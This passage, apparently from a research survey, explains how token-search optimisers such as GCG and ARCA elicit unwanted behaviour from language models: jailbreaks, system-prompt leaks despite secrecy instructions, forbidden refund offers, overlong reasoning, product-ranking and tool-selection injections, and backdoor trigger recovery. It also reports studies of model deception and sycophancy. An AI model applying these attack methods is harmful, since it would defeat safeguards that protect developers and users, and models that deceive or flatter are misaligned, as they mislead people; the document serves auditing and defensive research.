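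After a reader asked for data in the comments on *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, the entrants tried to elicit each of 80 strings from four starting points, with at most 50 rounds per run. Replacing GCG's ordinary loss with mellowmax raised the share of successful runs from under an eighth to over a fifth. The entrants cautioned that the organisers had trained the models to resist GCG with the ordinary loss, so any unfamiliar objective might have had an advantage.

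In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) pursue the same aim more simply. They stop counting increases in a token's probability once it passes 0.6, at which point greedy decoding is certain to choose that token.

### When the string appears and the behaviour doesn't

For a jailbreak, the target string is only the start of the response, and the search succeeds only if the model goes on to comply. In the 2023 competition, Straznickas and colleagues were surprised at how often Llama-2 produced the target string and then refused. They forced it to say that it would be happy to explain how a minor could buy a gun illegally, and it followed this with a laughing emoji, "Just kidding", and a refusal. When they forced it to begin giving tips on bullying a child, it got as far as "Hey kid" and then refused mid-sentence.

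Some of these failures come from the way the search lowers the loss. Thompson and Sklar found that the search repeatedly produced prompts containing part of the target string, which the model then repeated. Llama-2 was especially likely to go back on an opening obtained this way. Jones and colleagues had met a similar problem with ARCA, and required the prompt and output to have no tokens in common. Straznickas and colleagues describe a search that appended a list of harmless topics to a request about tax evasion. Llama-2 produced the agreeing sentence, then promised "safe and respectful answers" to the whole list. In each case the search lowered the loss but the auditor learned almost nothing about the behaviour, a problem researchers call objective hacking.

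In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how much the objective contributes to attack failures. They ran 800 GCG attacks on four chat models, using the usual objective of making the reply begin with "Sure, here is" followed by the request, and labelled the replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed. Llama-2 mostly refused. Gemma-2 rarely refused, but its replies were nearly always incomplete or off-topic, and one reply to a request about planting a bomb gave gardening advice. Attacks with a lower final loss led to fewer refusals but more incomplete or off-topic replies, so the overall failure rate hardly changed.

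They then repeated the experiment without the optimiser, writing the opening into the model's reply themselves and letting the model continue. This is equivalent to a search that reaches a loss of zero. Outright refusals vanished, but most attacks still failed, so a better optimiser wouldn't have helped.

The usual opening, "Sure", is also harder to elicit than it needs to be. Thompson and Sklar give an example where Llama-3-8B begins its reply to a harmful request with "Here" with probability 4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> and "Sure" with probability 8 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. If an auditor requires "Sure", the search has to overcome the model's usual style as well as its safety training.

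AdvPrefix chooses openings for each model and request. Models without safety training write candidate replies, and the program cuts openings of various lengths from them. It prefers openings that the target model already finds fairly probable, and that lead to a full answer when someone writes them into the reply (it tests each one with 25 continuations and a judge). The two criteria pull against each other, since a longer opening commits the model more firmly but is harder to produce, and a weighted sum settles the balance. The search can also accept any of several openings *t* in a set *T*:

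$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log \sum_{t \in T} p(t \mid x).$$

On Llama-3, the new openings raised GCG's success rate from 14% to 80% when it optimised the whole 40-token prompt, and from 16% to 70% when it added 40 tokens to a fixed request. A stronger search had helped little with the original objective. Doubling the added tokens from 20 to 40 on the same model raised the success rate from 13% to 16% with that objective, compared with 54% to 70% with the new one. The judge that scored these results had also helped to choose the openings, which could have inflated the gains, but Zhu and colleagues report similar relative gains with three other judges.

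An auditor who had stopped at 14% would have greatly overestimated Llama-3's resistance, even though the optimiser was working properly. Uncensored models readily supply the new openings for harmful requests, but an auditor looking for a behaviour that nobody has yet seen has no comparable source.

### Scoring the prompt and the output together

ARCA's φ(*x*, *o*) frees the auditor from naming the reply in advance. Jones and colleagues used this form to look for harmless prompts with toxic continuations. With *m* prompt tokens and *n* output tokens, their score is

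$$\phi(x, o) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\big(1 - p_{\text{tox}}(x_i)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{tox}}(o_i),$$

where *p*<sub>tox</sub>(*v*) is the probability that the token *v* is toxic when it stands alone. The first sum rewards innocent words in the prompt, the second rewards toxic words in the output, and ARCA adds its usual reward for outputs the model finds probable. A pair counted as a success if every prompt token was below 0.01, at least one output token was above 0.5, and the model really produced the output.

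Jones and colleagues score toxicity one word at a time, although good classifiers read whole sentences. They tried neural toxicity classifiers in the objective but dropped them because the search returned non-toxic text that the classifiers rated toxic. A classifier learns from text that people write, while an optimiser tries thousands of strings that nobody would write and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it finds the classifier's mistakes. A table of single-word scores has fewer mistakes to find. It also takes little compute, since the program can fill it in once before the search begins.

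The table has its own errors, though they are predictable. The insult "People are the worst" would score poorly because its words are ordinary, although ARCA did find prompts that lead to it when given it as a fixed target. The formula also adds up the scores of all the output tokens. Suppose an obscenity has a toxic probability of 0.9 and a neutral word 0.001. Three obscenities then score −0.3, while one obscenity with two neutral words scores −13.9. Both outputs meet the criterion for success, but the search is strongly biased towards the first, which is less like something a person would say.

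Errors like these matter less in a search than in a filter. Jones and colleagues point out that a deployed filter using φ blocks every harmless reply it misjudges, while an auditor can read the pairs a search returns and discard the bad ones. But the auditor can't recover the failures that φ steered the search away from.

The auditor can use the same form for other behaviours by changing the two terms. To find French prompts with English continuations, φ adds a measure of how French the prompt's tokens are to a measure of how English the output's tokens are. To make the results more readable, Jones and colleagues added a fluency term and fixed the first few words, such as a celebrity's name followed by "is a".

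### Imitating another model

Instead of describing the behaviour, an auditor can supply a model that already shows it. Thompson and Sklar fine-tuned a copy of the target model on 2,500 harmful replies, which was enough to undo its safety training. They let this reference model begin a reply *t* to the plain request *r*, and then searched for a prompt *x* that makes the original model predict the same next tokens:

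$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{v} p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid r, t_{<i}) \, \log p(v \mid x, t_{<i}).$$

*t*<sub><*i*</sub> is the part of the reply before token *i*, and the inner sum runs over the vocabulary. This is a distillation loss, which developers normally use to train a small model to imitate a large one. Here the weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes.

Suppose the reference model would begin with "Here" 60% of the time, "To" 30% and "Sure" 10%. Token forcing would push one of these towards 100%. The distillation loss is lowest when the original model has the same mixture, so the search doesn't have to force one exact wording. The reference is also a slightly altered copy of the original, so the text it writes is usually text the original could plausibly write. In practice, Thompson and Sklar use token forcing for the first few tokens and distillation for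 the rest, with penalties that keep the prompt fluent.

Their attacks succeeded on 96% of 520 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with the 56% they list for GCG. The difference can't be attributed to the distillation loss alone, because they also let the optimiser insert and delete tokens and use longer prompts.

Zhu and colleagues note that token forcing is the special case in which the reference always gives the same reply, and they raise some objections to the general form. There may be no prompt that reproduces the reference's behaviour, and then the loss stops falling. If the reference's replies vary a lot, one or two of them represent it poorly, and searching over many takes a lot of compute. Auditors also have to obtain the reference. Developers often have a version of their model from before safety training, but for a suspected behaviour such as sabotage, someone would first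 have to train a model to commit it.

Imitation can also target the model's internal activations. Thompson and Sklar tried a version that minimises the squared difference between the two models' activations at layer 20. Straznickas and colleagues had earlier used a single direction. They averaged the activations at one layer over 50 sample replies that showed the behaviour, giving *v*<sub>bad</sub>, and did the same for a refusal, giving *v*<sub>good</sub>. The search then maximised

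$$\cos\big(h(x),\; v_{\text{bad}} - v_{\text{good}}\big),$$

where *h*(*x*) is the activation at the same layer for the current prompt. (Searches for prompts that activate one internal feature use a similar score.) In principle an auditor can use this without knowing any of the words in which the behaviour would appear.

Activations measured over the model's reply worked badly as an objective. Swapping a token in the prompt can change the reply, and therefore the activations, so the score jumps about for reasons unrelated to the search's progress. Thompson and Sklar's version avoids this problem by holding the reply fixed.

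The direction also captured features of the replies other than the behaviour. When Straznickas and colleagues ranked the sample replies by it, most of those at the bottom showed the behaviour but either mentioned that it was illegal or had unusual formatting. Maximising this score would therefore also favour replies with no legal caveat and ordinary formatting. The ranking was still useful for removing poor samples.

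### Scoring sampled replies

A search can get closer to *J*(*x*) by generating several replies and letting a judge rate them. The gradient doesn't have to pass through the judge, thanks to an identity that reinforcement learning has long relied on. Since the gradient of *p* equals *p* times the gradient of log *p*,

$$\nabla J(x) = \sum_{y} U(y)\, \nabla p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, U(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

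The right-hand side is an average over replies the model generates, so the program can estimate it from a few samples. For each sample it needs only the judge's rating and the gradient of the reply's log-probability, which token forcing also uses. This method is called REINFORCE, and *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* built it into GCG.

The paper weights each reply by its rating minus the average rating of the others. If a judge rates four replies 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has a weight of 1 − 0 = 1 and each of the rest has 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The search then changes the prompt to make the harmful reply more probable and the harmless ones less probable. If all four replies are rated 0, every weight is zero and the search has nothing to guide it, which is the same problem as with a pass-or-fail score. This usually happens at the start of a search against a safety-trained model.

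A small constant shifts the weights so that the search moves away from the sampled replies when all of them have failed. The samples include a prewritten opening that agrees to the request and, once one has been found, the most probable harmful reply so far. The judge's ratings are almost always near 0 or 1, so it also rates the replies cut off after 20, 40 and 80 tokens, in case a reply starts harmfully and then becomes harmless. The program scores the 512 candidate prompts by computing how each would change the probability of the existing replies, so it doesn't have to generate new ones for every candidate.

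On Llama 3 8B, REINFORCE raised the success rate to 73%, from 35% with token forcing, which targets an agreeing opening. Both methods were also tested on a version protected by circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce incoherent text when it meets harmful content. Token forcing succeeded in 2% of cases, which would make the defence look nearly perfect to an auditor who relied on it, but REINFORCE succeeded in 23%. When the search started from harmful replies that the unprotected model had given, the rate was 50% on the requests for which such replies existed.

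Most of the improvement seems to come from how the search chooses among candidates. The search did well even when the gradient used to shortlist them came from the old objective, and random swaps chosen by the new score beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. According to the paper, a different rating would let the same method test for factual errors, or for knowledge that a developer had tried to make the model forget.

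Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, try an objective that needs neither a target nor a judge during the search. It maximises the entropy of the first token of the reply, meaning how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible first words:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x) \log p(v \mid x).$$

The sum covers only an allowed set of tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one, so that the search can't improve the score by producing control tokens. Under the optimised prompt, a model that usually opens with a refusal opens in many different ways, some of which lead to harmful answers. After only five rounds of GCG against Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of 50 sampled replies was harmful for 64% of requests, compared with 46% for token forcing. With a single reply after 250 rounds, token forcing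 did better, at 37% compared with 29%. The objective appeals to auditors because it doesn't presuppose any particular failure, though a judge still has to sort through the replies.

### How far can the judge be trusted?

The success rates for REINFORCE have a weakness because the search tried to raise the ratings of the same judge that scored the final replies. The paper reports no systematic problem in a random sample of examples, but later work gives more reason for concern.

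In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers agreed with an automatic judge on only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies it had marked as harmful. (The paper prints its percentages the wrong way round.) Four other judges then rated a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average did little better than chance. Guessing would rate a random harmful reply above a random harmless one with probability 0.5. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four, JailJudge, did so with probability 0.64 for ordinary GCG and 0.48 for the REINFORCE version.

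These figures make judges look worse than they are in general, because the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the remaining replies were flagged by a judge, and those are the ones an auditor would report. The study also followed several attacks from start to finish and found no clear rise in the harm that people saw in the replies. Judges could be nearly unanimous and still wrong, so polling several is a weak safeguard.

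Beyer and colleagues reached a compatible result with an automatic judge. During a GCG run against Llama 3.1 8B, refusals became rarer, but the remaining replies were no more likely to be seriously harmful at the end than at the beginning. This is expected with token forcing, which rewards only agreement. The REINFORCE version showed nearly the same pattern even though its objective does reward harm, and Beyer and colleagues say they don't know why. Whichever objective an auditor uses, the final verdict should come from a judge that wasn't used in the search, and people should read at least a sample of the hits.

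### Behaviours that no single reply can show

Each of these objectives scores one prompt and the replies to it. Jones and colleagues list failures that no single prompt-output pair or objective can specify among the tasks their method leaves unsolved.

Some of these behaviours only need a score that covers more than one reply. If a model gives worse advice to people with certain names, each reply may look acceptable on its own, and the fault lies in the difference between them. An auditor could search for tokens that make the replies to two prompts, identical except for the name, as different as possible. The same method would work for a model that changes its answer to flatter the user, using one prompt that states the user's opinion and one that doesn't.

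Deception is harder to score because it depends on what the model believes. If a model says that a file doesn't exist when it does, the words are the same whether the model is lying or mistaken, so any φ(*x*, *o*) gives both cases the same score. A search for false statements would mostly return mistakes, because mistakes are common. For example, ARCA found that GPT-2 mistakenly completes "Oklahoma Senator" with the name of a senator from Texas.

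To separate the two, the objective needs a term for belief. One option is to ask the model the same question in a neutral setting and reward prompts that make it contradict that answer. But a strange enough prompt could simply confuse the model, and its neutral answer is weak evidence of what it believes under that prompt. The alternative is to read the belief from the model's activations as it replies. This has the same difficulties as activation directions, and the search may also find prompts that produce false readings, as it did with the toxicity classifiers.

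Deception can also corrupt the scores for other behaviours. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Panfilov and colleagues (2025) on models that respond to harmful requests with deceptive answers that sound dangerous. A judge that reads only the reply counts these answers as successful attacks, and a search guided by that judge will look for prompts that produce more of them.

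## What unwanted behaviour have such searches found?

Prompts found by token search have made language models insult celebrities, misstate facts, repeat confidential instructions, promise refunds and reason for several times as long as a question needs. Almost all of this evidence comes from models with public weights, and much of it from small ones. In some experiments, researchers wrote the unwanted sentence in advance and searched only for a prompt that produced it. In others, they specified a kind of output, or a target that changed with the context, so the prompt couldn't simply contain the answer.

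### Prompts that lead to a chosen output

The first large set of results came in 2023, when Jones and colleagues ran ARCA on GPT-2 (a version with 762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). In one experiment they fixed the output in advance. They started from 1.8 million comments on online articles, kept those that at least half of the annotators had considered toxic, and grouped the short ones by length. This gave 68 target outputs of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. For each target, they ran ARCA from five random starting points at every prompt length from two to eight tokens.

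ARCA did better than AutoPrompt in nearly every setting, and GBDA solved fewer than 1% of the three-token targets on GPT-2. But every optimiser, including ARCA, usually failed on three-token targets.

Many of the successes reveal little about GPT-2. It completes "winners and" with "losers" and "guinea" with "pig". "Losers" and "pig" are insults as standalone comments, but the completed phrases aren't. Other pairs look worse, such as "Kenyan native functionally" followed by "illiterate", but "functionally illiterate" is a stock phrase, so GPT-2 might have written "illiterate" without "Kenyan native" in the prompt. Before reporting a prejudice against Kenyans, an auditor would have to swap in other nationalities and see whether the completion changed.

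A second experiment used the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022 as targets, which lets the auditor check whether the completed statement is true. On GPT-2, ARCA found a prompt for a senator's name in 72% of runs, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt. On GPT-J, the figures were 58% and 50%. Many nonsensical results were lists of capitalised words, so Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with lowercase prompts only. ARCA's success rate fell to 55% on GPT-2 and 41% on GPT-J, and AutoPrompt's fell further, to 30% and 26%.

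Some of the completions were false. GPT-2 continued "Kansas Treasurer" with John Kennedy, who had been treasurer of Louisiana. Others were out of date, such as "Florida governor" followed by Rick Scott, who left that office in January 2019. Every successful search produces the target name, so the auditor learns which description leads GPT-2 to it. This works only if the prompt describes something. Jones and colleagues also list "Russia USPS chairman", followed by Senator Ed Markey, as a factual error, but the prompt describes nobody, so it's hard to say what GPT-2 got wrong.

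### Leaving the output open

The other two experiments specified only the kind of output to look for. In one, ARCA reliably found non-toxic prompts with toxic continuations on both models and at every combination of lengths tested, while AutoPrompt always failed. In the other, ARCA used prompts that opened with a famous name and "is a" or "has a", and found hundreds of toxic statements about celebrities.

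These prompts are less innocent than the criterion suggests, because the score rates each word separately and words such as "unborn" and "underage" pass. In one example, GPT-2 continues the prompt "Barack Obama is a legalized unborn" with "child murderer". No single word in the prompt is an insult, but together they read like the start of a hostile sentence about abortion. Completing that sentence is still a failure for a model that someone might deploy, though a milder one than producing the insult after a neutral prompt.

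The search for French or German prompts with English continuations has a similar weakness. ARCA found some, and AutoPrompt again found none. ARCA failed more often than in the toxicity task, which Jones and colleagues attribute to the greater difficulty of making a model switch language. They also scored the language word by word, with a classifier that covers 176 languages. Every word in one of the "French" prompts, "lieu chef tenant axe", is also an English word, so GPT-2's English continuation is less surprising than it would be after a real French sentence.

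The prompts ARCA found to elicit toxic comments were closer to ordinary text on GPT-J than on the weaker GPT-2, although the objective did not reward this. Jones and colleagues took this as a sign that the method would improve as models did. The prompts found on chat models a year later were mostly gibberish, but safety training and a different optimiser may explain that.

### Leaked instructions

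In early 2024 Geiping and colleagues used GCG on Llama-2-7b-chat to produce a much wider range of failures. They sampled 50 replies to each prompt they found and measured how much of the target text appeared in them. Their "success rate" is the average overlap, so a rate of 90% doesn't mean that nine attempts in ten succeeded completely.

Their most informative result came from a search for one string of tokens that would make the model repeat whichever system prompt came before it. They added an order never to reveal the instructions to the system prompts, and averaged the loss for each candidate string over 16 of them. They then tested the string on system prompts not used in the search. In the example they give, the model reproduced 90.4% of the text.

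The search had never processed these system prompts, so it could not have written them into the string. The model copied them from its context, despite an explicit instruction not to. This makes the leak better evidence than a reply that matches a fixed target, and the same risk applies to any secret a developer puts in a system prompt. A harder version, in which the model had to send its instructions to an outside address through an email command, scored 54.7%. The string that Geiping and colleagues found for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 62%, and the one for Vicuna-13b scored 40%.

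They also restricted which tokens the search could use. The overlap varied a great deal between sets, and not in line with their size:

| Permitted tokens | Tokens in the set | Average overlap with the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Latin characters | 6,090 | 0.82 |
| Non-alphabetic characters | 1,582 | 0.80 |
| ASCII (unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation) | 25,420 | 0.73 |
| Chinese characters | 700 | 0.63 |
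| ASCII without code | 24,021 | 0.60 |
| Single characters | 94 | 0.15 |

A search limited to English words scored 0.25. Removing brackets, dots and programming keywords, only about 6% of the tokens in the ASCII set, lowered that set's score from 0.73 to 0.60. Geiping and colleagues argue that models trained on code treat code-like input as a program to carry out, and that the conversational rules they learned in safety training apply less strongly there. The scores fit that explanation, but a low score can also mean that GCG searched a set badly, so the 0.25 for English words doesn't show that readable prompts are safer.

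### Refunds and endless replies

In another test, Geiping and colleagues set up a chatbot for a car dealership. They told it in the system prompt that all sales were final, that its answers were legally binding, and that it must not give refunds whatever the complaint. When 64 tokens found by the search were added after a customer's request, the model offered a complete refund and asked for the customer's bank details. Its output overlapped 100% with the target reply, compared with 41% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2.

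The experimenters wrote that offer themselves, just as they chose the random number in their other demonstration. Several of the prompts found contain mangled pieces of the offer, such as "offer", "gladly" and "bank details", so the model was partly copying. The test shows that a determined user can obtain a promise that the system prompt forbids, but it doesn't suggest that the bot would make such a promise in response to an ordinary complaint.

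Searching for a prompt that produces a fixed target can also expose a weakness that the target does not specify. To make the model reply at excessive length, Geiping and colleagues used the phrase "Hello There", repeated 24 times, as the target. Llama-2's replies had averaged 128 tokens, and the longest of 50 replies was 178. The prompt found by the search raised the average to 6,019. The model soon stopped repeating the greeting and continued with gibberish, so the greeting served only to move it out of its usual conversational style.

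They could also do the reverse, with a string of 16 tokens that made the model end its reply immediately, whatever request came before it. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but Geiping and colleagues point out that an outsider could use the same method to halt an agent, a model that takes actions through other software. The search failed to raise the model's internal activations far enough to cause a numerical overflow, which could have spoiled the replies to every user in the same batch. Building prompts from emoji or invisible characters alone was also difficult.

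Geiping and colleagues found several glitch tokens as a by-product of their searches, including "Mediabestanden" and "oreferrer", when they counted which tokens kept recurring in the prompts they had found. A glitch token enters the vocabulary because its string was common in the text used to build the tokeniser, but it is rare in the model's training data, so the model may respond to it unpredictably. Others had reported such tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Geiping and colleagues believed they were the first to find them in Llama. Developers can remove these tokens by checking the tokeniser.

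### Searching for refusals

In the clearest case of a search used to learn about a model, Geiping and colleagues looked for tokens that would make Llama-2-7b-chat refuse regardless of the text before them, the reverse of a jailbreak's usual aim. A refusal is harmless, so developers have little reason to fear such a prompt, but the words that the search found are of interest.

The search for prompts that Llama-2 would refuse turned up words about bombs, murder, guns and Nazi masks, often combined with requests to act, such as "write" and "create". The objective specified a refusal but no topic, so the topics reflect what the model had learned to refuse. Geiping and colleagues infer that its safety training concentrated on concrete harms and on requests for action. Meta kept the preference data from that training private, but the search gave indirect evidence of what it contained.

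The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. Geiping and colleagues give a handful of examples without a success rate, and they could not check the inference against the private data. The search also looks for the words that most strongly produce a refusal, which aren't necessarily the words that appeared most often in training. "Bomb" might strongly produce refusals after a few hundred examples because it has few innocent uses in a request. Running the same search on a model whose preference data is public would show how closely the words match the data. The examples also became harder to interpret as the number of searched tokens grew, which is a reason for an auditor to keep the prompts short.

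Geiping and colleagues tried to suppress Llama-2's refusals by searching for prompts that made a list of standard refusal messages improbable. The search found prompts that made every message on the list unlikely, but the model still refused, in imitation Shakespeare, with lines such as "Verily, I say unto thee, it is impossible for me to promote...". The jailbreak failed, but an auditor can learn from it that Llama-2's refusals didn't depend on a few set phrases.

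*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) applies the idea to a reward model, which scores a chat model's replies during training and so shapes what the chat model learns to say. The paper scores every one-token reply and uses GCG to search for the longer replies with the highest and lowest scores. The search needed the changes from *Faster-GCG* because, on sequences of two to five tokens, the original algorithm tended to return to sequences it had already tried.

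The prompts included opposite questions, about the greatest thing and the worst thing, and the word "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers to both. If the scores depended on what an answer meant, a reply that insults a group in answer to one question should not score as badly in answer to the other. The low score seems to attach to the word itself, and a chat model trained on such scores might learn to avoid mentioning the group at all. This search returns replies that anyone can read, and because it scores them directly, they were not caused by a strange prompt.

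### Overlong reasoning

Newer models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each extra step takes time and electricity. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) used a separate GCG search for each maths question to find ten tokens that lengthen these steps. They worked on two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama and one on Qwen.

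Their objective has three parts. The first forces a long sample of reasoning, up to 3,000 tokens, which they obtained by prompting the model to be thorough. Most words in such a text are predictable whatever the question, so this part counts only the 1% of tokens that depend most on the prompt. The second rewards words that often open a new line of thought, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The third discourages the model from stopping. For a target of *n* tokens it is

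$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stop}}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big[ p_t(\text{end of reasoning}) + p_t(\text{end of reply}) \big],$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the model's probability of producing that marker at position *t*. In tests on the Llama-based model, forcing the sample alone gave an average of 1,100 reasoning tokens. Adding the penalty on stopping raised this to 1,447, and all three parts together gave 1,914.

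Without the searched tokens, that model had averaged 574 tokens of reasoning on the same 50 school-level questions. The searched tokens raised the Qwen-based model's average from 169 to 1,531. When Si and colleagues added ten random tokens instead, the averages were 496 and 167, so the increase came from the search and not from adding just any gibberish.

Accuracy on these questions rose from 70% to 92% for the Llama-based model and from 82% to 88% for the other, while on a second dataset it rose or fell by two points. A test that checks only the answers would miss the problem, even though the energy used on the school-level questions more than doubled. The extra reasoning was not necessarily all excessive, since some of it may have helped the Llama-based model answer correctly.

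The prompts had mixed effects on other models. Prompts found on the Qwen-based model lengthened the average output of OpenAI's o3-mini by 596 tokens and that of the full DeepSeek-R1 by 260. Prompts found on the Llama-based model lengthened o3-mini's average output by 245 tokens but shortened DeepSeek-R1's by 87. Si and colleagues suspect that prompts transfer better when both models split text into tokens in the same way, as DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen-based model do.

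Stopping a reasoning model early has proved harder than stopping Llama-2. *When LLMs Copy to Think* (2025) reports that GCG achieved all five aims in the simplest setting. In a harder one, where the searched tokens had to appear in both the prompt and the model's output, it consistently failed to end either the reasoning or the reply. A single case took about six hours. The paper estimates that a prompt meant to work across many inputs would have taken 80 days in one setting and more than 8,000 days in another, so neither was attempted. *CODE* (2026) lists fine-tuning the model and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads) as other ways to cause overlong reasoning.

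### Recommendations and tool choice

A shopping assistant receives a list of products with their descriptions and ranks them for the user. *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024) describes a search for tokens that a seller could add to a product's description to raise the product's rank. With the products listed in a fixed order, 1,000 rounds of GCG made a fictional coffee machine the top recommendation. When the experimenters shuffled the list, the added text improved the product's rank in about 40% of 200 trials, lowered it in a few and made no difference in the rest.

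*StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of search on four open models with shuffled lists. The promoted product's average rank was between 3.5 and 5.8 in lists of ten, and between 3.6 and 5.2 in lists of eight. A product ranked at random would average 5.5 and 4.5, respectively. The GCG text therefore gave little or no visible advantage for some models, although the product's rank without added text would be a fairer comparison.

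Their own method adjusts token probabilities continuously, as GBDA does, and includes a fluency term. It reached average ranks of 1.5 to 2.5, so the weak GCG results understate how easily these models can be swayed. But in both studies, the bias comes from text that a seller inserts. An auditor who wants to know whether an assistant favours certain brands without such text would have to search for neutral requests that produce biased rankings, which is a different objective.

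Agents choose tools by reading their descriptions. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, wrote a two-part description for a malicious tool. One part gets the tool onto a shortlist made by a retrieval program, and the other gets the language model to choose it from that list. They built one version with gradients, using HotFlip's token swaps for the first part, and one without. Both versions got the tool onto the shortlist in every case on one benchmark. The version without gradients had a 96.43% overall success rate against GPT-4o, but that isn't evidence for what a gradient-guided token search can do.

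An auditor may not need an optimiser to find this weakness. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) compares various edits to tool descriptions, apparently made without a token search, and reports that they change which tools ten models use. An auditor could try such edits first and use the search only on agents that withstand them.

### Hallucination, sycophancy and deception

Token search has done poorly at producing a familiar failure, answers that the evidence doesn't support. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) gave models a question and a document containing the answer, then searched for rewordings that would make the reply depart from the document. They adapted GCG to swap words in the question itself, allowing only replacements that a language model rated as likely in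 context and that kept the meaning similar. A judge then checked that the final question had kept its original meaning.

Across five open models and three datasets, GCG turned between 0% and 27% of the originally faithful answers into unfaithful ones. On Qwen 3 4B it never exceeded 2%. Methods that had a language model rewrite the question mostly did better. One, which used the model's output probabilities, reached 61% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 24% for GCG. The rewritten questions were also far more natural. Swapping one word at a time is a poor way to paraphrase, because a good paraphrase often changes several words together.

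Sharma and colleagues used "Unable to answer" as GCG's target string for every question. In about 40% of GCG's successes, the model declined to answer, hedged or claimed that it lacked information, while only 6% contained unsupported or made-up content. Declining to answer when the answer is in the document is a fault, but few people would call it a hallucination. The low success rate is weak evidence of how readily these models invent things, because the search optimised for the target string rather than for made-up content.

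There appears to be no published token search for sycophancy or deception. Researchers study both with fixed tests instead. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, at 13 stages of training across five families of models. Giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before the models' later training but present in every version after it. An auditor doesn't need an optimiser to find behaviour this easy to provoke, but a search might help with a model that passes such tests.

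Tests for deception rarely have a known right answer, but a game can provide something close to one. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) compares what 18 models announced in a simple game with what they then did. Eight of them deceived significantly less often when reminded that lying is morally wrong. A token search could use the mismatch between announcement and action as its score, but a prompt that merely confused the model would also score well.

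## Can the search recover a behaviour known to be there?

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know which input triggers it, so they can check whether a search finds that input or a different one with the same effect. Searches guided by the probability of a target string have almost always found a different one. The methods that did recover planted triggers used additional information, such as the weights of closely related models or text the model had memorised during training.

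### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

A "trojan" or "backdoor" is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until its trigger appears. *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* describes the trojan track of a contest hosted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, in which entrants had to discover the triggers in a given model. The organisers fine-tuned two open models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model contained 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. In one example, an innocent sentence about investing one's income led the model to write a terminal command that tampers with the computer.

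Entrants received far more help than an auditor could normally expect. They had the weights of both the altered model and the original, the full list of target strings, and the triggers for 20 of the targets. Their task was to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), they could first practise on a development model, whose results didn't count towards the final ranking.

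Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give the formulas for the contest's two metrics. Both use BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) compares the target string with the model's greedy output after a submitted trigger. Recall compares the submitted triggers with the true ones. If a target has *m* true triggers, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>m</sub>*, and an entrant submits the set *S*, then

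$$\text{recall for the target} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}(s, y_j).$$

The formula matches each true trigger with the most similar submission and averages the results. Entrants submitted 20 triggers per target, which gave them several chances at each match. The final score was the average of REASR and recall. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Method | REASR (produces the target) | Recall (resembles the true trigger) |
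|---|---|---|
| Randomly sampled sentences | – | 0.14–0.17 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| Universal triggers (Wallace and colleagues' method) | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

Straznickas and colleagues won the track for the smaller model and came second in the other, scoring 97% and 98% for producing the targets. They had measured 100% on their own system and attribute the difference to numerical effects of a different batch size. No team identified the true triggers, and none exceeded 17% on recall. Straznickas and colleagues estimate that random guesses score 14 to 16% because some words match by chance. The winning entry still received about 0.58 because the final score averaged the two metrics.

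The winning team and the public code both used GCG. The winners tuned its settings, which cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17, and replaced the usual loss with mellowmax. Better optimisation raised REASR from 7% to 99%, but recall rose only from 11% to 17%, about what random sentences achieve. An auditor who saw only the rise in REASR might think the problem nearly solved.

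Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, revisits these results without running new searches. He warns that both metrics depend on the contest's rules, and that a recall of 0.17 is an average similarity between texts, not the share of triggers that entrants detected. He concludes that reverse-engineering triggers is currently unsuitable for auditing and that developers should concentrate on controlling their training data.

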